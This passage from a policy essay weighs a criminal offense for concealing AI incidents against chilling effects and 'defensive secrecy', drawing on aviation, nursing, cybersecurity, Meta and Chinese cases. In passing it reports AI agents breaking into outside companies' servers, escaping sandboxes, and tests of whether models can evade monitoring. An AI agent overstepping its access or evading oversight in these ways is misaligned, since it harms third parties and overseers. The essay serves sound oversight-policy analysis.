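The Danish immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, it has already harmed somebody, so the incident looks more like an accident than a near miss. A law that copied these exclusions might give developers no protection for the incidents the public most wants to hear about.

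### The American system

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

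The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a voluntary reporting program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and asking NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns. The program received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

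The program's protection is narrower than its reputation. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who broke a rule can still be found in violation, but escapes a fine or a suspended license if:

- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate"
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
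- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it

NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators without removing the names. The FAA can also act on a violation it hears about from someone else. Lawyers who advise pilots recommend NASA's reporting program to "anyone who will listen", but they caution that the word "inadvertent" is a complication (AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*).

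So tens of thousands of people a year report despite large gaps in the immunity they are promised. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that people will report without complete immunity. The growth in reports does not show how much immunity contributed, since the program has offered incentives to report from the start and air traffic has grown greatly in 50 years. Most of the people reporting are also pilots, cabin crew and controllers describing their own working day, while an executive deciding whether to reveal a theft of model weights has more to lose and fewer colleagues who make similar reports.

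Elsewhere in Europe, air traffic safety improved after two fatal collisions in 2001 and 2002, but incident reporting did not. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, blamed the lack of legal protection for people who report. The psychologist Patrick Hudson also lists reasons for silence that legislation can't remove. People fear prosecution, but they also stay silent because they expect to look unprofessional or because their bosses don't want to hear about problems (Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*).

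### The nurse who reported her own mistake

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative called Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet but didn't find the drug, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name. She then used an override that unlocked more drugs, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. Murphey died after Vaught gave it to her.

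Vaught reported the error at once. The hospital fired her, yet it came much closer to concealment than she did. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, the hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It also reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

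In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation and lost her nursing license. The hospital received no punishment for the error. A state investigator testified that the cause of death on the death certificate had seemed odd to her but that she did not investigate it as a possible crime.

RaDonda Vaught's conviction angered many nurses. The American Nurses Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught* warned against "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing, predicted that nobody would admit to nearly giving the wrong drug after the verdict, according to KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict*. The same article describes a nurse practitioner in Oregon who quit four days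 after the verdict, partly because of it. It also quotes a nurse who supported the conviction and thought nurses who would hide errors should leave the profession anyway.

### Did nurses stop reporting?

For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. The interviews explain well why a nurse might hide an error. But the researchers did not count any reports, and eight volunteers recruited through posters and word of mouth are not a representative sample of nurses.

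Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, also points out that the fear predated the verdict. It extends beyond the courts, too. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 52% said they feared judicial issues, and the same share said they would rather not report an error than look incompetent in front of coworkers.

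Pennsylvania has the largest database of patient safety reports in the United States, and its hospitals must report even errors that harm nobody. If the verdict had scared nurses across the country out of reporting errors, the number of reports there should have fallen and stayed low.

| Year | Reports submitted | Hospital reports per 1,000 patient days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 288,882 | 29.5 |
| 2022 (verdict in March) | 256,679 | 27.9 |
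| 2023 | 287,997 | 30.0 (first half of the year) |
| 2024 | about 315,000 | 32.5 (preliminary) |
| 2025 | 326,672 | 32.0 (preliminary) |

The total fell by 11% in the year of the verdict, based on the figures in *Patient safety trends in 2021* (Kepner and Jones, 2022) and the Patient Safety Authority's *Annual report*. But Kepner found that the hospital rate had already been falling for two years. Prosecutors had charged Vaught before that decline began, so the case may have contributed, though the pandemic is a more likely cause.

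Reports then recovered within a year. *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024) found that medication errors, the kind Vaught had made, grew more than any other type as a share of all reports. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) recorded another increase but warned that yearly changes may reflect facilities' reporting practices more than their safety.

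Two large hospital systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, also saw more error reports in the year after the conviction, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* Hackensack had made reporting easier and begun rewarding staff for catching problems early, and the decline of COVID-19 gave staff more time to file reports. A hospital whose nurses had become afraid to report errors would also have been less likely to discuss it with a trade magazine.

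None of these figures includes an independent count of errors, so the share of errors that nurses reported could have fallen even as the number of reports rose. Nurses in Pennsylvania may also have reacted differently from those in Tennessee, where the prosecution took place. Still, the forecast that nobody would speak up was wrong. Better software and a friendlier manager were enough to outweigh any lasting chill.

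### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

In early 2023, a few months after the Uber verdict, Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 security chiefs and found that 62% were concerned about personal liability. In its 2024 survey the figure was 66%. Proofpoint sells security products to these executives and benefits when they feel exposed. It also asked about their feelings, so the figures don't show that anyone turned down a job or hid a breach.

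Between the two surveys, the SEC gave them another reason to worry. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software and used it to break into government agencies' networks. The SEC accused the company and Brown of misleading investors about its security, and relied heavily on internal messages and presentations in which staff had described the weaknesses frankly.

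The case was civil, so Brown never faced prison. In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of it, including the claims about what SolarWinds had told investors after discovering the attack, which he found rested on hindsight and speculation. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, but the SEC dropped what was left of the case in November 2025. Although Brown won almost everything, his two years as a defendant in a fraud case would not much reassure a security chief who wonders whether frank internal emails are dangerous.

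Dwyer, whose law firm advises companies on data breaches, warns that companies may stop calling the FBI after the Uber verdict. A company that voluntarily reports an intrusion and later learns that it was worse than it thought may not know whether it must update its report, or whether prosecutors could treat the first account as misleading because it left out a ransom payment. If either is possible, a company that gives an incomplete account takes a legal risk that it could avoid by saying nothing.

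Dwyer's remedy is a written promise from the Justice Department that reporting some information will not create a duty to report more. This would be too generous for AI incidents. A developer could report that an intruder had entered its network, then learn that the intruder had copied its best model and say nothing further. A better promise would protect companies that make honest mistakes in early reports, as long as they correct them.

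### South Korea's law on workplace deaths

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is harsher than any proposal for AI. Since January 2022, chief executives have faced at least a year in prison, or a fine of up to 1 billion won, if they neglect their safety duties and a worker dies as a result. The law first applied to businesses with at least 50 employees and to larger construction projects, and since 2024 it has covered businesses with at least five employees.

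Labor ministry figures show little immediate effect. In the act's first year, deaths rose from 248 to 256 in the businesses it covered and fell from 435 to 388 in smaller ones still exempt. Total deaths fell from 683 in 2021 to 589 in 2024, but a slump in construction, the most dangerous industry, probably explains part of the decline.

Deaths are hard to hide, so these numbers are a poor test of concealment. Injuries are easier to hide, and Korean researchers have long suspected employers of hiding them, because the country reports strangely few injuries for its number of deaths. The act can't have caused that pattern, which predates it, but may have made it worse. An executive whose neglect leads to serious injuries to two or more workers in one accident faces up to seven years in prison, while the maximum for concealing a workplace injury, under a separate law, is one year.

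A Korean manager who thinks only about the criminal sentence therefore has a good reason to hide an injury if the hospital and the worker will cooperate. The executive in the worked model of deterrence has a similar reason to hide an incident when the incident is also a crime.

### Would trivial reports bury the serious ones?

Banking is the standard cautionary example of over-reporting. American banks must report suspicious transactions and can be fined for missing one, so they file millions of reports a year. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that heavy fines for failing to report can lead banks to report so much that investigators learn less.

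A large volume of reports is manageable if someone sorts them. Expert staff at NASA screen every report. The agency has received over 2.3 million and issued about 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In Pennsylvania, about 96% of reports concern events that harmed nobody, and analysts look for patterns in them.

AI developers could overwhelm a regulator with reports much faster than pilots or nurses could, because their monitoring software already generates alerts. An officer who feared prosecution could forward every alert to the state with little effort and, if model weights were stolen, later say truthfully that the alerts had included the theft. California's Office of Emergency Services would need staff who could identify serious incidents among the alerts.

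### Punishing the mistake and punishing the hiding

Vaught's prosecution, the Korean act and the sanctions that Danish controllers feared all punish people for the mistake or the harm, whereas a concealment offense would punish them for hiding it. Had Tennessee prosecuted only concealment, Vaught would have been safe, and the people at legal risk would have been those who decided what to tell the regulators and the medical examiner. Nurses' anger over her case is therefore weak evidence against a concealment offense. Many of them were angry that she had suffered for being honest while the hospital had not suffered for being dishonest.

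People under pressure may still not trust prosecutors to distinguish concealment from a discreet investigation. Imagine that a security lead at an AI company sees a large data transfer that could be a theft of model weights or a badly labeled backup. The lead asks two engineers to check quietly and tells everyone else to wait, because a false alarm would be embarrassing and a real thief might be watching the company's messages. Nine days later they confirm a theft, and by then somebody is selling the model. To a prosecutor, the instruction to check quietly now looks like the start of a cover-up.

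Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) found experimental support for this worry. They asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those told that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying.

Hindsight should be less of a problem when the offense requires knowledge and not just negligence. But jurors usually infer knowledge from circumstances, and when a theft seems obvious afterward, they can easily assume, wrongly, that the accused recognized it at the time. The nine days put the security lead at much less risk if the law counts them from confirmation and the lead has written down why the team was still unsure. However, a lead who fears prosecution may keep no notes.

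Staff who could not be charged themselves might also report less. If a warning email would give a manager the knowledge required for criminal liability, an engineer may hesitate to send it to a manager he or she likes, and the manager may make clear that such emails are unwelcome.

### The person with the knowledge and the person with the power

A security or safety lead usually learns of an incident first and understands it best, and the lead's messages are evidence of that knowledge. The chief executive hears a summary, perhaps by phone, and then decides with the lawyers whether to tell anyone. An offense that depends on knowledge is therefore easier to prove against the lead, who has less control over disclosure.

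The cases fit this pattern. At Uber, prosecutors charged Sullivan, the security chief, but not his boss. Brown was the only individual the SEC sued over SolarWinds, and he was not yet the company's chief security officer when the attack came to light. In Nashville, the state prosecuted the nurse. Sullivan is the least sympathetic of the three, since he ran the cover-up, but a capable person considering a safety post at an AI company could reasonably notice that none of the three defendants ran the organization they worked for.

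South Korea's act instead places liability on the person with overall authority over the business. Many large companies responded by appointing chief safety officers, partly hoping that prosecutors would treat the officer as the responsible person. Prosecutors have mostly charged chief executives anyway.

Personal risk could also give a safety lead more influence. A lead who wants to report a stolen model now has to argue that it is right to do so, against colleagues worried about the share price. "I could go to prison if we don't" is harder to dismiss. But the threat helps only if the lead can contact the authorities without the chief executive's permission, and if the chief executive could be charged too. Otherwise the chief executive can tell the lead to wait for the lawyers, and leave the lead as the only person whose knowledge of the theft prosecutors can prove.

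## Defensive secrecy: not looking and not writing down

A chief executive who leaves the safety lead as the only person who provably knew of the theft could still face the safety lead's testimony. Both would be safer from prosecution if nobody at the company had discovered the theft, or if nobody had written it down.

An offense that depends on knowledge therefore gives companies a reason to avoid knowledge. Defensive secrecy means not looking for problems, not writing them down, or passing the facts through lawyers, so that prosecutors and plaintiffs can prove less later. It differs from a chilling effect, such as an engineer deleting a worried email out of fear, because the company does it on purpose, for example by ordering all its engineers to keep such worries out of email. It also differs from concealment because there may be nothing yet to conceal, as when a developer cancels a search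 of its logs that might have found no intrusions.

### Ways of not knowing

A developer that wants to know less can run fewer tests or ask narrower questions. For example, it could test whether a model answers textbook questions about pathogens, but never whether a layperson can make a pathogen with the model's help.

If the company does learn something alarming, staff can tell the executive by phone. The executive then knows, but a prosecutor has only people's memories to prove it.

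The company can also put its lawyers in charge of the investigation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if their purpose was legal advice. A related rule protects material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both can extend to technical experts whom the lawyer hires. If a security chief hires an investigator after a break-in, opponents in a lawsuit can probably demand the investigator's report, but the company has a better chance of withholding it if its law firm does the hiring.

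Privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. A prosecutor can still ask an engineer what the logs showed on the night of a theft, but must first learn that the theft happened and which engineer to ask.

### Breach investigations without reports

The best evidence on these habits comes from ordinary data breaches. For Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, the researchers conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. (Forensic investigators are the technical experts who work out how hackers got in.)

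None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report. One had obtained written reports about three quarters of the time before the order, and at most a quarter of the time after it.

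Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a server was vulnerable. Some lawyers kept security recommendations out of reports because a client that followed only three of nine would look negligent if hackers later exploited a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed. Written reports were more likely when the company had good security and was unlikely to be sued, so serious failures were less likely to be documented.

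The investigations also suffered. Lawyers often preferred investigators who had never worked for the client, because that strengthened the claim to privilege, but these investigators then had to learn the client's network during an emergency. Some lawyers limited the main discussions to a few decision makers and asked the employees who knew the systems best to leave the call once they had answered questions.

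Regulators received little in writing. One law firm never gave them documents and offered only to answer questions orally. One regulator described having mostly stopped asking for reports because companies usually had none.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that these interviews can't establish how common each practice is or what causes it. They did not record the conversations or interview companies' own general counsels. But the lawyers described their own conduct, some of it unflattering, and the investigators confirmed much of what they said.

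More reassuringly, fear of lawsuits had affected what companies wrote down much more than whether they tested their security. Lawyers softened the results of tests that companies ran before any breach, and one told a testing firm to leave an especially bad report in draft. But most of the people interviewed thought companies rarely skipped such tests for legal reasons, because preventing a breach was worth far more than avoiding an embarrassing document.

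### Meta and the questions it stopped asking

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best documented case of a technology company accused of limiting research into its own harms. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher there from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta tightened control of research after another employee, Frances Haugen, revealed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021.

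Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, said in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that a lawyer had to approve every stage of research on sensitive topics. In one of his studies, 44% of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, and women reported more distress from it than men. He said Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" for it to know. He also said Meta had outside contractors store reports of harm so it could claim not to know about them. According to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*, a second former researcher, Cayce Savage, said she was told not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

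If the allegations about the missing questions and the contractors are true, both practices are clear examples of defensive secrecy. Sattizahn's most serious allegation is that Meta ordered him to erase evidence that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts in virtual reality. That would differ from defensive secrecy because it would destroy knowledge the company already had.

Meta denies the allegations. A spokesperson called them "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (Serino, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*).

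Judges who have seen some of the documents disagree about them. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, she applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. She needed only probable cause, so she did not find that Meta had committed fraud. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

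In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field (2026), *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. That July, the District of Columbia's highest court left a D.C. judge's orders in place, but it said only that Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have them overturned, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. That test is hard to meet, so the ruling is a weak endorsement of the orders.

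Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed Meta in that appeal. Their *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". Lawyers have good reason to tell employees not to speculate in writing, since early theories about an incident are often wrong. But the same advice becomes a problem when it keeps the company from finding out whether a theory was right.

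The breach lawyers were worried about lawsuits, and so were Meta's, on Judge Williams's reading. Defensive secrecy is therefore common even without the threat of prison. Neither case shows how much more of it a concealment offense would cause, but it would presumably cause some, because the executive who decides what the company investigates would also be the person at risk of prosecution.

### Death ceilings in China

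In 2004 China's central government gave each province a "death ceiling" for several types of accident. Officials reported the deaths themselves, and those in a province that exceeded its ceiling had worse chances of promotion.

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) shows a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling for each category of accident, which suggests manipulation. If officials had counted honestly, the totals should have ended up slightly above the ceiling about as often as slightly below it. Officials may have prevented some deaths by taking more care as they approached the ceiling, but nobody controls accidents precisely enough to stop just short of it.

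The program may also have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that extended safety incentives to city officials, though officials had reason to undercount deaths. According to the American Economic Association, Fisman advises anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the safety inspector, who can either make things safer or manipulate the measure.

The ceilings could cost an official a promotion even if he reported deaths honestly, whereas a concealment offense would not punish honest reporting. The comparison with AI is closest where a developer's own tests determine what it has to disclose. Such a developer can manipulate the result more easily than a Chinese province could, because a dangerous ability that nobody tests for leaves no evidence, unlike a fatal accident, which leaves a body and a grieving family.

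### The decision to search

Anthropic did not notice its agents' intrusions into outside systems until it looked for them in July 2026. Before then it could not have concealed them because it did not know about them, and a concealment offense would have given it no reason to look.

The earlier model of an executive's choice can also include this decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's logs record an intrusion nobody has noticed. As before, an executive who discloses an intrusion loses 10. An undisclosed intrusion has a 40% chance of coming out, in which case the executive loses 10, or 30 if concealment is a crime and the executive knew about the intrusion.

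| Choice | Expected loss if concealment is legal | Expected loss if concealment is a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Search, and disclose any intrusion | 5 | 5 |
| Search, and hide any intrusion | 2 | 6 |
| Don't search | 2 | 2 |

When concealment is legal, a selfish executive loses nothing by searching, and can quietly fix whatever turns up. Making concealment a crime works as intended on an executive who has already searched, because disclosing is now better for them than hiding. But an executive who hasn't searched yet does better by not looking than by searching and then disclosing or hiding, and so will search only if finding and fixing the problem is worth more than 3 on the same scale.

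Developers often have their own reasons to investigate an incident. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers has to worry that they will damage its own. If someone steals one of its models, it needs to know how in order to protect the others. This fits the finding that companies keep testing their security despite the legal risk. Dangerous capabilities, however, mostly threaten other people. Learning that a model can help a stranger make a weapon gives the developer an expensive problem and little direct benefit, so defensive secrecy would probably do the most harm in capability testing.

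California's SB 53 makes this easier. As LawAI points out, the summaries of internal risk that large developers send the state cover only the assessments they choose to conduct, so a developer that assesses the risk less thoroughly has less to report. It could still comply with the law after dropping a test of whether its unreleased models can evade monitoring, provided it had not promised that test in its own safety framework.

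The EU's AI Act is stricter, since it requires providers of the most capable models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, the results should describe a "fully elicited" model, meaning the testers seriously tried to bring out everything it can do. This at least gives a regulator grounds to object to a deliberately weak test.

### Willful blindness

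Under the long-standing criminal law doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers (text on FindLaw).

SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed the patent and approved the fryer.

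The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew it was causing others to infringe a patent, and that willful blindness would count as knowledge. It requires two things:

1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha met both requirements, partly because it had kept information from its lawyer. If a client asks for legal advice but leaves out the crucial fact, that omission can therefore become evidence against the client.

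The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the test could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge. The Court kept the test narrow. "Deliberate indifference" to a known risk does not meet it, and someone who knows of a substantial risk and does nothing to investigate is only reckless.

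Suppose an engineer tells the head of testing that an agent appears to have logged in to a hospital's server overnight, and that the agent's transcript would settle the matter. The head of testing agrees that it probably happened, orders the engineer not to open the transcript, and has it deleted. A jury could easily find willful blindness. (The deletion might also be a crime in itself, if he meant to keep the transcript from federal investigators.)

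Now suppose that in January the head of testing decides against software that would scan transcripts for intrusions, because he would rather not know what it might find. In March an agent breaks into the hospital, and nobody notices. The head of testing deliberately avoided knowledge, but he never believed that this intrusion had probably happened. Under *Global-Tech* he was at most reckless, so a concealment offense that requires knowledge would not apply to him.

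Prosecutors might argue that, after the incidents of 2026, anyone running thousands of agents with internet access must believe that some of them have probably broken into something. That argument will get stronger if such incidents remain common. Still, a jury would have to find that the executive actually believed it, and he could say he left out the software because it was expensive. The doctrine is therefore weak against a company that arranges for its executives never to form a specific suspicion, though it works against an executive who suppresses one.

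### A duty to look

A legislature can deal with the second executive by requiring companies to look for incidents. LawAI wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them, expressly "to disincentivize willful blindness". A company without such procedures would break the law even if nobody there knew of an incident, so the state would not have to prove what anyone believed.

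In the model, a penalty for not searching would change the executive's choice if its expected personal cost were above 3. SB 53's current fines are too small to do that at a leading developer.

It is also unclear which detection procedures would count as reasonable. Even a company that is honestly looking will overlook things, as Anthropic did in its first scan, so the law would have to judge the procedure rather than its results. A simple rule, such as scanning every transcript of an agent that had internet access, would be easier to enforce than a general standard, but could soon become outdated. Detection procedures also find only what has already happened. Only testing can show what a model could do if somebody asked, so California would need a separate duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

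### Records and outside testers

A duty to detect incidents does little good if the company deletes the evidence. LawAI proposes that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, which would help once someone has identified the incident. But a developer that never identifies one could keep deleting its transcripts every month. A rule that covered ordinary logs would prevent this, but it would require more storage and reduce the privacy of the people whose conversations are logged.

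Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a trade for data breaches that could also suit AI incidents. A new legal privilege would cover a company's work in responding to a breach, and sharing that work with regulators or insurers would not waive the privilege. Companies could then write candid reports without having to give them to plaintiffs. In return, a separate and preferably automatic process would preserve the raw evidence, such as server logs, for anyone entitled to sue or investigate.

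Two existing federal laws let companies share some information about cyberattacks with the government without giving up privilege, but neither requires them to write a report in the first place. The trade addresses that weakness. In a concealment case, however, a candid internal report may be the best evidence of what an executive knew. The legislature would have to let prosecutors use it for that purpose, and some companies would then go back to discussing incidents by phone to avoid a written record.

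Outside testers are another way to uncover problems that a company does not want to know about, because the company cannot control what they find. But the interviews about data breaches give reason for caution, because investigators depended on a small number of law firms for work and feared upsetting them. One lawyer said that "when we say jump," they ask "how high?" A developer could also hire its testers through a law firm and claim privilege over the results.

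The payment card industry has a better arrangement. After a breach involving card data, a certified investigator must examine the company, and the findings go to the industry's standards council even if they are unfavorable. The equivalent for AI would be testers who report directly to a public authority. LawAI's proposal would let California's Office of Emergency Services examine a developer's systems with the help of outside experts, but only when investigating an incident. Testing before an incident would be more useful for finding dangerous capabilities.

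### When secrecy is legitimate

Some secrecy protects the public. If AI agents escape from a sandbox through an unknown flaw in widely used software, publishing the details immediately would show hackers how to exploit it. Publishing exactly how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be worse. A company that has just discovered a theft may also need to stay silent for a few days while it finds out whether the thief is still inside its network.

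Publishing a software flaw can help attackers, so security researchers have long told the maker privately, allowed time for a repair, and published afterward. The same approach separates legitimate secrecy from concealment, which keeps an incident from someone entitled to know about it. A developer that reports a flaw in full to the responsible authority but not to the public has concealed nothing from the authority. If it tells neither, the risk of helping attackers explains why it did not tell the public, but not why it did not tell the authority.

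Keeping reports confidential therefore removes most of the security objection to compulsory disclosure. California already exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law. LawAI also proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness and publish anonymized findings, so that developers could fix the flaw before attackers heard of it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

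Companies will still worry about where a confidential report goes next. A regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that many lawyers assume sharing with one part of government means sharing with all of it. That assumption had some basis, since one lawyer said the Federal Trade Commission often asked for anything a company had given another agency. Government computers also get hacked, and a collection of unrepaired weaknesses in the most capable AI models would attract hackers. These are good reasons to limit who can read the reports and how much technical detail they contain. An agency could also inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's offices without taking a copy.

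However, a confidential report to an authority does not warn a victim such as RubyGems. A developer can usually tell the victim which systems the agents reached and which passwords to change, without revealing how the agents escaped.

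## What an offense of concealing an AI incident would have to define

A developer that reports an incident to the authorities and warns the victim has not concealed it from anyone entitled to know. Before a legislature can imprison an executive who does neither, it has to decide who must report, what they must report, to whom and by when. It must also decide what the executive must have known and intended, whether silence is enough for guilt, how severe the punishment is, and whether the company may pay any part of the penalty.

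### Who owes the duty

The company should have the duty to report, since it has the logs and the staff. It is harder to say which people commit a crime if the company fails to report.

A law could cover everyone who knows about an incident. About 30 people knew of Uber's breach, and under such a law prosecutors could have charged any of them, including engineers with no say in what Uber told the FTC. Engineers at an AI company would have a good reason not to read each other's alerts. A law could instead cover one named officer, much as Sarbanes-Oxley covers two certifying officers. Everybody would know whose job it was to report, but a chief executive could keep that officer uninformed or let them take the blame.

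It would be better for the offense to cover senior officers who know of an incident and have the authority to report it or to stop others from reporting it. That includes the chief executive and the chief security officer but not the engineer. Each officer would need a legal right to report without anyone's permission, because otherwise a chief security officer could go to prison for obeying the chief executive's order not to report.

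The offense would have to specify whether it covers company lawyers. A general counsel often learns of an incident while giving confidential advice, and a duty to report it would conflict with the duty to keep a client's secrets. An exemption for lawyers who only advise seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't protect executives merely because they copied a lawyer into their emails.

### Which events trigger it

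A broad trigger, such as "any serious risk to the public", would cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But it would also leave executives unsure which incidents count, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. LawAI's proposal for California suits a criminal offense better because most of its triggers are observable events, such as someone copying a model's weights. Its catch-all category, for near misses and anything else the developer considers important, should carry civil penalties at most.

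Dangerous capability findings are harder to define. LawAI would cover them through quarterly risk reports, in which a developer would have to disclose any conclusion that a model was, or probably soon would be, dangerous enough to contribute to a catastrophe. The developer would also have to update the state within 24 hours when a risk "substantially exceeds" the level it last reported. A regulator can apply that standard, but in a criminal trial experts would probably disagree about whether a risk had met it.

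A threshold that the developer writes down before the test would be easier to enforce. If the developer specifies in the test plan that three successes among ten untrained volunteers count as dangerous, anyone can check whether a result meets that threshold. The developer would be tempted to pick a threshold its model will never reach, so the authority would need the power to set one itself.

### Who must hear of it, and how soon

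Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or an adversary exploits them, as reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Because a foreign government's theft of a model is mainly a federal concern, a federal agency would be the natural recipient of a report. But nobody should go to prison for telling the wrong agency in good faith, so a report to any of several listed agencies should satisfy the requirement.

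The law should also require the developer to warn anyone it can identify whose systems the incident reached. Such a warning would have helped RubyGems far more than a report to the California state government would have.

The company and the officer need different deadlines. The company could have 72 hours, as it will in New York from 2027, and face a civil penalty if it is late. The officer would commit a crime only after 15 days, California's present limit. The longer deadline would protect people like the security lead who spent nine days finding out whether a data transfer was a theft. The officer's 15 days should start when they learn of the incident, even if a colleague learned of it weeks earlier.

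A team might try to delay reporting by never quite confirming its suspicions. The company's own reporting duty could therefore extend to suspicions it has not resolved within a fixed period, again with a civil penalty.

### What the accused must have known

Negligence is too low a standard for concealment, which is deliberate. Recklessness has more appeal because it could reach an officer who sees signs of a theft and does not order an investigation. But a jury looking back might also find the careful security lead reckless, because she too knew of a serious risk and waited.

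Knowledge of the event is a better fit for concealment. Courts could still use willful blindness against an officer who suppresses a specific suspicion.

The offense would also have to specify whether the officer must know about the duty to report. Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *Lambert v. California* (1957). Los Angeles had made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering. Lambert did not know about the rule, and the Court overturned her conviction because her conduct was "wholly passive" and nothing would have alerted her to the duty. This argument would be weaker for an AI executive with a legal department, and the legislature could easily avoid it by requiring covered officers to sign a statement each year that they have read the reporting rules.

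### Is silence enough?

Misprision requires an active step to conceal the crime, for good reason. An act is evidence of intent, whereas officers may stay silent because each thinks another has made the report. But an offense of concealing an AI incident is meant for people like the chief security officer who changes the passwords and tells nobody. If it required an active step, that officer could avoid liability by staying silent.

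The offense could require proof that the officer meant to keep the incident from the authority or the victim. Prosecutors would usually need evidence beyond the officer's silence, such as a message telling a colleague to leave the incident out of the board's briefing. An officer who says and writes nothing about the incident might therefore avoid conviction, even if they meant to conceal it.

### The penalty and who pays it

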